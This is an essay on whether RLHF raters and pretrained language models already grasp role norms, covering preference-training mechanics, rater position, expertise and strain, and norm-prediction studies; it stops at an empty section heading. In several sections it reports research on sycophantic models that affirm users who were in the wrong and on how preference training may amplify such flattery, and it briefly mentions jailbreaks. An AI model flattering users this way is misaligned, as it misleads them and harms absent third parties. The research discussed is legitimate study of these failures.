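# Do Human Raters and Pretrained Language Models Already Know the Norms of Social Roles?

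## The argument that role norms are already in the data

Role norms are shared expectations about how someone in a role or relationship should treat the other party. People expect a doctor to keep a patient's secrets and a teacher to correct a pupil's mistakes, though most never learned these expectations as written rules. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now act as tutors and companions. As part of their training, people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Critics doubt that these choices can teach a model how a tutor or friend should treat someone. Skeptics of this criticism reply that the people choosing already apply role norms without being told to, and that models have absorbed the same norms from human writing.

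Suppose a student types "What's the answer to question 4?", where question 4 is a quadratic equation from that evening's homework. A good tutor would usually hold the answer back, ask how far the student got, and point to the line where the factoring went wrong, because the tutor's job is to leave the student able to solve question 5 alone. A friend in the same class may just send the answer, especially at midnight with the homework due at eight. A calculator or search engine should return the two roots, and it would be defective if it prompted the student to reflect on the method instead. The roots are correct in every case, but whether to give them depends on who is answering, not just on the request.

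In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make the same observation about AI products: behavior that suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a teaching assistant or a search engine.

### What role norms consist of

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, offer a systematic account of role norms, which they call relational norms. They start from the pairs that ordinary language already names, such as teacher and student, boss and employee, or two friends. For each pair they ask which of four "cooperative functions" people expect the relationship to serve:

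- Care: giving benefits in response to need, with no specific repayment expected.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits tit for tat, with both sides keeping track.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people who have unequal authority, where the senior party earns trust partly by educating and mentoring the junior one.
- Mating: finding and keeping sexual partners.

A relationship can call for a function or forbid it, strongly or weakly. People consult the resulting profile, which is nearly empty for a calculator, when they judge an action, usually without noticing that they do. On this scheme, the tutor's relationship to the student is mainly hierarchical, with a duty to educate, and is also transactional if someone pays for the lessons. Friendship is based on care, and friends typically avoid keeping track of who did what for whom. It also involves little hierarchy, which may be why a friend who insists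 on giving a lesson can seem condescending where a tutor would seem conscientious.

One of their examples shows how much the profile can change a verdict. A user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking elsewhere for help. This reply looks like a malfunction if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it may look like a sensible boundary if the chatbot is a math tutor or a financial advisor, even if the user finds it frustrating.

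The scheme has some empirical support. In a US sample, measurements of these expectations predicted people's moral judgments about behavior in different relationships better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. Those relationships were all between humans, and Earp and colleagues expect the details to vary between cultures even if the four functions turn up everywhere. They also stress that the scheme describes what people expect of one another, not whether those expectations are good. This descriptive notion is the right one for asking what raters and models know, but a language model could match a society's role norms exactly and still treat someone badly.

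A response that breaks the norms of its role is a relational failure, even if it is accurate or pleasant. Examples include a tutor sending a student the two roots of an equation and a calculator that doesn't display them.

### How preference training works

Developers start with a base model, a network trained only to predict text. It has no particular disposition to answer anybody. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then runs on into stray facts about governors, executive orders and calendar years, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two clean sentences. Given the student's request, a base model might produce the roots, question 5, or a forum user's complaint about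 the teacher, since all of these are plausible continuations of human text. These tendencies, which the model has before any feedback, are its pretraining prior.

The classic three-step method for turning a base model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team used it to make OpenAI's InstructGPT, and hired 40 contractors for the work based on a screening test.

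In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the base model to imitate them.

In the second, the model produced several responses to the same prompt and the contractors ranked them. A ranking breaks down into pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ for a prompt $x$. About 33,000 prompts went into this dataset. The developers then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect numbers to choices they needed an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

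$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. When the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. When they differ by 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over all the pairs.

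In the third step the developers let the assistant generate responses, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the assistant towards responses that scored well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the standard form of this step, in which training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

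Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimization pressure. Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from responses that the starting model wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the assistant close to those responses. A high score means less when a response is very different from them. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want.

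The frozen copy in the formula is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty discourages departures from that model. It does not restore tendencies of the base model that the supervised examples have already trained away.

Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one of three methods that developers now apply after pretraining, along with supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses automatically checkable rewards. A program can check whether the roots of a quadratic are correct more easily than whether a student should have received them, so developers teach role norms largely through the examples in fine-tuning and the comparisons in preference training. Lambert writes that preference training mostly concerns style and subtle preferences that people find hard to quantify, and role norms fit the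 second category rather well.

### Why critics expect a gap

The case for a gap begins with how little of a relationship a rater sees. In the InstructGPT setup, raters saw a prompt and a handful of responses. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page. The largest category by far, at 45.6%, was text generation, such as stories and outlines, while chat made up 8.4%. If a prompt comes from a student, a rater judging one response can't see what the student asked yesterday or whether last week's hints worked. Later datasets may well have a different mix, and some include longer conversations, but a rater comparing responses still judges one moment in a relationship that may last months.

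Raters often are not told what the relationship is. Suppose they see the student's question without knowing who is answering. Six in ten picture a search engine and choose the roots; four in ten picture a tutor and choose the hint. The score difference that best fits these choices is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favor of the roots. The raters did not disagree about tutoring, but the reward model receives the same data as if they had. If the optimization pressure is strong, the third step of training can turn this modest preference into a model that gives the answer almost every time.

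Instructions to raters help less than one might hope. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists ways in which preference data goes wrong, several of them relevant to roles. Raters who share values may still read a word like "helpful" differently. When a response has both strengths and weaknesses, such as a hint that teaches well but frustrates the student, raters tend to judge it by whichever aspect is salient. When they are unsure but must choose, their choice may express no preference. The proposed remedy for forced choices is an "unsure" option, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some versions of preference training let raters record a tie. A tie would keep a guess about the role out of the data, but it would not add information about the role.

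In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add a more theoretical objection to the score itself. A single score assumes that the rater can weigh every relevant value against every other, such as honesty against kindness, and arrive at one ranking. They think this is reasonable in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, and one of their examples is solving math homework, where correctness trades off against verbosity. This example treats homework as a problem to be solved. They don't list the trade-off that matters when a tutor is answering, which is between finishing the homework tonight and learning the method.

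Still, the single number seems to me-free of blame in at least part of this.

The score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the reward model can rank the hint above the roots when the prompt specifies a tutor and do the reverse when it specifies a calculator. Part of the objection to single-number scores is therefore an objection to prompts that omit the role. Even when the prompt specifies the role, some roles contain real dilemmas, as when a friend must choose between comfort and candor. A reward model that learned from judgments in one context may also rank badly in another, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unlikely to generalize.

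### The skeptical reply in five premises

A skeptic can grant most of these facts about the procedure and still deny that they lead to relational failures. The reply, laid out in steps, runs as follows:

1. Raters have tacit knowledge of role norms: they apply the norms reliably without being able to state them as rules.
2. Raters use this knowledge when they compare responses.
3. Pretrained models already represent the same norms, because human text is full of them.
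4. Training preserves what the raters and the pretraining supply.
5. So the relational failures that remain come from missing context or missing memory.

This chain of argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from different authors, some of whom would reject the whole. Leibo and colleagues come closest to making the full argument.

Their notion of an implicit norm captures the first premise. Nobody can state precisely how close to stand to someone in conversation, yet people agree on who is standing too close. They may not know why they follow the norm. Similarly, a rater might choose the hint over the roots and, when asked why, say only that it "felt more helpful".

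Despite their criticism of preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support the second premise. They argue that existing methods already work to align models with norms specific to a task or role, because raters judge responses against a standard rather than reporting what they themselves would enjoy. However, the standards they cite are helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, which belong to a general-purpose assistant. Raters' ability to apply these does not show that they switch to a tutor's standard when the model is acting as a tutor. A result from InstructGPT has the same limit. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its responses at about the same rate as those who had. The reward model had evidently learned more than the quirks of particular raters, but the standard the raters shared could be quite generic.

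In support of the third premise, Leibo and colleagues revisit an old problem in AI safety. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones, and researchers once thought that designers would struggle to specify such common sense. Leibo and colleagues argue that a language model already has it, so a developer can simply tell the model to behave as a human janitor would. Earp and colleagues similarly expect role-specific systems to "inevitably learn from" the norms in their training text. Some experimental work also supports the premise. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports the result stated in its title, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, encode five broad kinds of moral concern as separate directions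 in their internal activity. These concerns are more general than role norms, though, and a model may represent care and authority well without representing when a tutor should withhold an answer.

The same study of moral foundations provides mixed evidence on the fourth premise. It compares base models with their assistant versions and finds that later training selectively rewires the existing moral structure rather than creating it from nothing. This supports the skeptic, because the structure predates the feedback. But rewiring does not fully preserve the structure, and the direction of the change varied between model families. The penalty in the training formula is only partly reassuring, because it ties the assistant to the supervised model, not the base model.

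On the conclusion, Leibo and colleagues write that the failures of current systems look like forgetting which part to play. Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt crafted to make a model break its rules. They also devote a section to the claim that AI systems often lack critical context. But forgetting a part fits awkwardly with the fifth premise. If the operator's instructions name the role and the model drops it anyway, it already had the context, and a record of earlier dealings with the user would not have helped.

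The reply depends most on its fourth premise. Norms can enter the model through the raters or through pretraining, and the reply could survive the loss of one source. If raters ignored roles and their choices were random in that respect, a model might keep the norms it had absorbed from text. A consistent bias among raters is a more serious problem for the reply. If raters regularly preferred the complete answer to the hint, they would be pushing against whatever the base model had learned about tutoring, and with enough optimization pressure their preference would win. The fourth premise therefore has to be stronger than it first appears, and claim that preference training preserves the model's behavior as well as its knowledge. Preference training changes which responses a model produces even where it leaves the knowledge intact, so a model could retain everything it ever learned about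 tutors and still send the roots.

### Four candidate causes

Suppose a school deploys a model as a math tutor, and the model answers a student's request with the two roots of an equation and no explanation. The missing explanation has four possible causes.

The first possible explanation is missing knowledge, where the model never gained a usable understanding of the norm that tutors hold back answers. The second is missing context. Perhaps the school's instructions never mentioned tutoring, so the model responded as a search engine would. The third is missing memory. The student and the model may have agreed yesterday to use only hints, but today's session has no record of it. The last is a faulty training signal, where the comparisons, or the scores learned from them, favored complete answers even when a tutor was answering. In that case, the model could know the norm, its role and the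 history and still send the roots.

The skeptical reply rules out missing knowledge and a faulty signal and leaves the other two. The difference matters in practice because a school can add a sentence to its instructions or turn on a memory feature in an afternoon, but only the developer can change what the raters saw and what the reward model learned from them.

Missing knowledge is harder to dismiss as a cause than the reply suggests. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested models on described scenes in which the right choice depended on social norms, then again with the norms listed in the prompt. The models could follow the norms once they had the list, and the study concludes that they lack a strong knowledge of implicit norms. It also attributes the failures to later training, which puts too little emphasis on ranking norms correctly. The other causes can't always be separated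 either. If the raters didn't know which role applied, the context missing when they rated becomes a faulty training signal by the time the model reaches the student.

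## What human raters bring to a comparison

The skeptic's first two premises are that people have tacit knowledge of role norms and that raters use it when they compare responses. Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the same person may judge a response differently as a bystander than as the one asking for help.

### Moral judgment across relationships

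*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct support for the first premise. A sample of 423 Americans, nationally representative in age, race and gender, first rated how far 20 common relationships ought to serve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. A negative score meant that the relationship ought not to serve the function. Roommates scored 87 for reciprocity but 25 for care. Bosses and employees scored 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Teachers and students clustered with bosses and employees and with parents of young children, all relationships in which one side has much more authority.

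To choose behavior for people to judge, the researchers then had 15 trained judges rate 86 everyday actions by how much each would weaken a given function, leaving aside whether the action was wrong. The final list had 12 actions, such as walking away from someone who is crying, which mainly weakens care. A new group of 1,320 participants, who had heard nothing about cooperative functions, rated how wrong the 12 actions would be. Each participant considered one of ten relationships, so some rated how wrong it would be for an employee to refuse a reasonable order from their boss.

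The first group's expectations predicted how wrong the second group judged each action to be. The full statistical model, which also included how common each action was and how narrowly it affected a single function, accounted for 63% of the variance in mean wrongness ratings. A model with only the expectations accounted for 30%, and one with only the commonness of the actions for 8%. This is roughly what we would expect from tacit knowledge, because the participants condemned an act more or less harshly depending on what people expect of the relationship, even though they had no theory to apply and no second relationship to compare it with.

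The support is uneven across the four functions. Earp and colleagues also checked whether pairs of relationships that differed more in people's expectations differed more in their moral verdicts. They did for mating (a correlation of 0.69) and care (0.50). The correlation for hierarchy was only 0.29, at the edge of statistical significance, and there was no reliable correlation for reciprocity (−0.10). The researchers suspect that their "reciprocity" combined the strict repayment people expect between strangers or in business with the mutual attention to needs they expect between friends. The transaction function in later work, including *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, covers only strict repayment. The weak result for hierarchy is a bigger problem for the skeptic, since a tutor's duties are mainly hierarchical. These correlations are the corrected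 values from *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024), which fixed several reporting errors without changing the conclusions.

The participants' task also differed from a rater's. The ten relationships in the second stage did not include teacher and student, or doctor and patient. Participants knew from the question which relationship to consider, whereas a rater may have to guess. They judged how wrong a violation was, while a rater often chooses between two replies that nobody would call wrong.

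That last difference could matter because people may blame someone for failing a duty without praising someone who fulfills it. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* summarizes earlier findings that people give moral credit for helping strangers but not for helping close relatives, even though they may consider it gravely wrong not to help family. Similarly, a rater might condemn a tutor who insults a student but give no particular credit to one who patiently holds back an answer, since tutors are expected to do that.

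Raters' norms may also depend on where they live. Earp and colleagues cite research in which Hindu participants from Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than participants from New Haven did. Two raters could therefore both have reliable tacit knowledge of friendship and still disagree about what a friend owes.

### Judging a response as an example of its kind

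Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that raters apply a standard rather than report what they would enjoy. They call the results "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which assess how good something is as an example of its type. For example, a student can recognize that a hint is good tutoring while wishing that the tutor had just sent the answer.

They separate these judgments from two other things people call preferences. A welfare preference concerns what is good for the person who holds it, and an all-things-considered preference also includes social and moral concerns. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developer has learned something about what users enjoy, but not much about whether the model ought to write the stories.

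If raters give goodness-of-a-kind judgments, their choices are evidence about a standard, and training succeeds to the extent that the model learns that standard. A rater with tacit knowledge of tutoring would therefore provide useful evidence about the tutor's standard.

But this argument only shows that a comparison reflects the standard the rater had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues paraphrase the question behind InstructGPT's comparisons as "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?" A rater who applied this question literally to "What's the answer to question 4?" would have to choose the response that gives the two roots over the one that gives a hint, because the student asked for the answer. The rater could know what tutors do and still correctly report that the hint follows the instruction less closely.

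The same limit explains why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that reward models will generalize. When raters judge whether a reply is a good answer, they don't judge whether it is good for the user as a whole or over an extended period, which is most of a tutor's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward model for each value and weighting the models by context, but they describe this as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. Someone would still have to judge replies with the tutor's role in mind.

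### Instructions and agreement

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) largely let their workers decide by intuition what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In another 2022 project, the InstructGPT team gave its contractors written instructions, which for the training data ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

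Bai and colleagues' approach leaves more room for tacit knowledge. A worker who feels that a hint is more helpful than an answer can choose the hint. Written instructions make the standard more uniform, but a contractor who closely follows a general instruction to be helpful might set aside an intuition about how tutors should act.

Agreement between raters was moderate in both projects. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their workers and Anthropic's own researchers. Both figures are above the 50% expected from choosing at random between two responses, so the raters clearly shared some basis for their choices.

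It is hard to tell from such figures whether they shared role norms. In the earlier example, six in ten raters pictured a search engine and four in ten a tutor. Two of these raters, picked at random, will make the same choice with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52,$$

which is barely better than chance, even if every one of them has identical views about tutoring. Raters could also agree almost all the time because they all prefer the longer and friendlier reply. Low agreement is therefore compatible with excellent knowledge of role norms, and high agreement with ignoring them.

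Some later methods rely less on intuition. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this and related methods make it more explicit that the target is a set of principles for good assistance. A developer who writes down "tutors should usually withhold the final answer" no longer needs raters to know it tacitly. So if a model trained this way behaves well as a tutor, that may not be evidence for the first two premises.

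Outsiders know less about how companies collect comparisons today. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, who work inside managed production systems, and they report that large AI companies rely on outside vendors for staff. The datasets that researchers can analyze typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and the rater's choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. None of these fields records which role the rater had in mind, so anyone testing the second premise on existing data has to infer the role from the prompt.

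### Position

A friend who hears about a quarrel should sometimes say "I think you were in the wrong". Whether a rater rewards this reply may depend on whether the quarrel is their own. Onlookers can judge it at a distance, while the user has just told the story from their own side. The other person in the quarrel usually doesn't see the conversation.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. They chose four posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum but supported by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, each participant imagined being the writer of one post and read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or sided with the forum. In a third experiment,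 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The affirming replies made participants rate themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They also made participants less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

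In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report quality ratings for one of the imagined experiments and for the live chat. In both, participants rated affirming replies 9% higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

These people had not obviously abandoned the norm that an adviser should be honest. They described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" and free from bias about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. They seem to have wanted an honest assessment and believed they had received it. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users are aware that models flatter them. Perhaps people who know this in general still find it hard to notice flattery about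 their own behavior. If so, these judges have the knowledge that the skeptic's first premise describes, but the second premise is false for them.

The ratings are not equivalent to training data, because each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater sees two side by side and might find the flattery easier to spot. The critical chatbot in the live experiment also had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most friends would be, and some participants may have marked it down for being one-sided. This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, because the critical replies there followed the arguments of the forum's own commenters.

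The experiments also included no neutral third parties to rate the same replies, so the effect of position is inferred by comparing paid participants with people who comment on a Reddit forum. These groups probably differ in other ways. The result is still suggestive, since participants preferred the affirming reply even though they had no real stake in the imagined conflicts.

The person absent from the conversation may suffer most from this arrangement. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider their perspective. People expect a good friend to remind them that someone else was hurt, but the person who was hurt, who would benefit most from that reminder, has no say in the rating.

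Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts leads to more sycophantic models than training on ratings from others. They give two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. The rater may find agreement more supportive or tactful, even without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and choose the reply that looks correct. If the second reason contributes much, the bias should be strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, because the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to hold the belief.

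Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that one person in five holds a certain misconception. Raters who hold it choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and raters who don't hold it choose that reply 30% of the time, out of politeness. If the authors of prompts that express the misconception rate the replies themselves, the agreeing reply wins 80% of the comparisons. If independent raters do it, the agreeing reply wins

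$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.40,$$

or 40%, and the correction wins the majority. The same population produces opposite training signals depending on who does the rating.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Their main experiments used existing reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies, and did not compare ratings from authors with ratings from other people. The two projects from 2022 differed in this respect. The workers for Bai and colleagues wrote their own half of each conversation and then chose between replies to it, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated replies to customers' prompts. But the projects also differed in so many other ways that we could learn little about the effect of a rater's position by comparing the resulting models.

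This evidence all concerns agreement and flattery, so it may not apply to other role norms. A student rating replies at midnight might well prefer the one that gives the two roots, while an onlooker might prefer the hint. But onlookers don't have to sit the exam, so they might instead care less about the student's learning than the student does.

### Expertise

Most people have been students and patients, so they can recognize a rude doctor or a tutor who does all the student's work. Professionals also follow norms that a patient or student rarely has reason to notice, such as how long a counselor should listen before offering advice. The first premise is most plausible for norms that everyone has to apply, like those of friendship, and least plausible for norms that people learn in professional training.

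The evidence from moral psychology fits this division but doesn't test it. Earp and colleagues deliberately chose mild, familiar actions, and none of the ten relationships they studied required a professional qualification.

The difference could matter in emotional support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a measured therapeutic response and an immediately validating one can both receive positive scores from sentiment-analysis software. The two responses differ in how soon the validation comes, how strong it is, and how much of the reply it takes up before the conversation moves on. A rater looking for warmth could miss the same differences. A trained counselor would be more likely to look for them, though counselors might disagree about which reply was better.

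Even if a company hires some professionals, their judgments may have little effect once it pools them with everyone else's. Suppose a user writes that their partner has left and they can't see the point of anything. Lay raters choose an instantly reassuring reply over a more measured one 70% of the time, and counselors choose it only 10% of the time. If one rater in ten is a counselor, the reassuring reply wins 64% of the comparisons. The best-fitting difference in scores still favors reassurance by $\ln(0.64/0.36)$, or about 0.58, compared with 0.85 without any counselors.

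Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar problem with judgments of harm. They expect that a model trained on pooled ratings will almost certainly cause harm if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. They note that the standard way of pooling comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its place in each voter's ranking. The rule gives no extra weight to voters who know more.

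One of their remedies is to choose raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to be better informed about it. This works less well for tutoring. The student is most affected by the tutor's reply but may be a poor judge of whether a frustrating hint was worth it, so a developer would have to choose between raters with the most at stake and raters with the most training.

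How far lay and professional judgments diverge probably varies by role and has to be measured. Cheng and colleagues had some of the data to compare them, because their human answers to general advice questions came from both Reddit users and professional columnists. But they pooled the two groups into a single baseline, in which human advisers explicitly endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time. A more direct comparison would have counselors or teachers choose between the same replies as lay raters, and would tell everyone which role the model was filling.

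### The rater's state

Even a rater with the right training and a suitable distance from the conversation may judge differently after a hard week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could lead raters to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that stay with the user's feelings for a long time before suggesting anything else. A strained rater might know that a counselor should sometimes challenge a client, and still choose the soothing reply because it is what the rater would want to hear.

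They explain with a simple model why a large number of raters would not solve the problem. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstrained rater chooses the soothing reply, $f$ the fraction of choices made under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The overall probability is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If a fifth of the choices come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points to their rate, the overall rate rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of about 0.12. The shift is small, but hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove it, because strain pushes choices in the same direction each time, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out.

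Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect. Raters who work for the same vendor may see similar material on similar schedules, so their judgments could move together. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they provide only as much statistical information as about 48 independent raters. A company that checks quality by measuring agreement might not notice the shift, since strained raters could still agree with one another.

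The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but reports no data from raters. Its values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is much less direct evidence about people who compare responses. These raters might experience strain if they alternate between comparisons and moderation or safety labeling, or if the prompts they rate involve abuse, self-harm or crisis.

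The hypothesis currently gives little reason to reject the second premise, but it describes a way the premise could fail that ordinary quality checks could miss. It most directly predicts that the more distressing content a rater has seen, the more they should prefer unconditionally validating replies. If raters' choices stay stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. Testing this requires records of what individual raters saw and chose, which only the companies and their vendors hold.

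## What pretrained models know about social norms, and whether they act on it

If raters give a patchy record of role norms, the skeptic can still rely on the third premise, that models absorbed the norms from human text before anyone rated a response. Models predict what Americans in general find appropriate more accurately than most Americans do, which supports the premise. The support is weaker for norms that depend on which society people live in or how two people are related. A model that predicts a norm correctly may still break it while carrying out a task.

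### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Pontus Strimling and three colleagues, provides the best support for the premise. It starts from a 2023 survey that paired 37 behaviors, such as arguing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as in church, on a bus and at a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The participants, coincidentally also 555, were all from the United States. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

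The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. These estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings. They missed the human average by 0.68 points on the ten-point scale, and every one of the 555 participants missed it by more. Because participants could only give whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still closer to the human average than the ratings of 553 participants.

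Three later models did nearly as well. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the average than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0%.

The comparison favors the models, because they had to predict an average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate singing on a bus 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so everyone misses it by two points, including people who know that opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, even though nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard rather than reporting their own taste. That is plausible, and close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about raters, but it doesn't remove the models' advantage.

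A follow-up on the same scenarios, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave people the same task as the models. When 320 people also estimated the population average, six models still clearly outperformed the typical person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about an average.

Some of the models' mistakes may be more about what a short phrase describes than about the norm itself. Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.43, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, and GPT-5 rated it too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people thought of hymns and scripture, whereas the models' estimates fit someone reading alone during the service. The error was even larger for reading in class, which participants rated 7.89 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated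 5.74 points lower. A longer description might fix these mistakes, although a student's message to a tutor is often just as short.

The errors also tend to be the same from model to model, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. To see why this matters, suppose that the four models' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that each pair has the average correlation, $\rho \approx 0.49$. Averaging the estimates of $n$ such models leaves an error variance of

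$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

For four models this is about 62% of $\sigma^2$, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring it below 49%.

People make bigger mistakes than models, but different ones. In the follow-up, averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate, and combining people and models beat either group alone. This counts against the view that pretraining makes raters dispensable, since a crowd of raters could correct a model on norms that most models get wrong. As before, this only works if the raters don't share a bias of their own.

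Two features of the original study limit what it shows about role norms. First, the scenarios vary the situation but not the relationship. Some situations, such as a job interview or a family dinner, imply roles, but no scenarios differ only in who the other person is. A model could therefore score very well without knowing what a tutor, unlike a friend, owes a student.

The other limitation is that all four models had already been through fine-tuning and preference training. Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' accuracy to statistical learning from text. Some of that accuracy may instead come from the people who wrote example responses or compared outputs during that training.

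An older study seems at first to count against the premise that pretrained models already know social norms. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) compiled 12,383 multiple-choice questions from the US school curriculum. The chat version of Llama 2 70B averaged 84.2%, which they report was 38.6% better than the base version, and they credit preference training for the difference. If they mean percentage points, as they seem to elsewhere in the paper, the base model scored about 46%, while random guessing would score 38%.

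One of the questions is which of four sentences describes a law, and a model of this size, trained on so much of the web, had very likely learned the answer. It probably had trouble answering in the required form, which the chat version was trained to use in supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about where the knowledge came from, though it does show how easily a test can underestimate a base model. The questions also cover history, economics and writing skills much more than how people should treat each other. The work on moral foundations discussed earlier avoids the problem of answer format by examining base models' internal activity, though only for broad moral concerns.

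### Differences between societies

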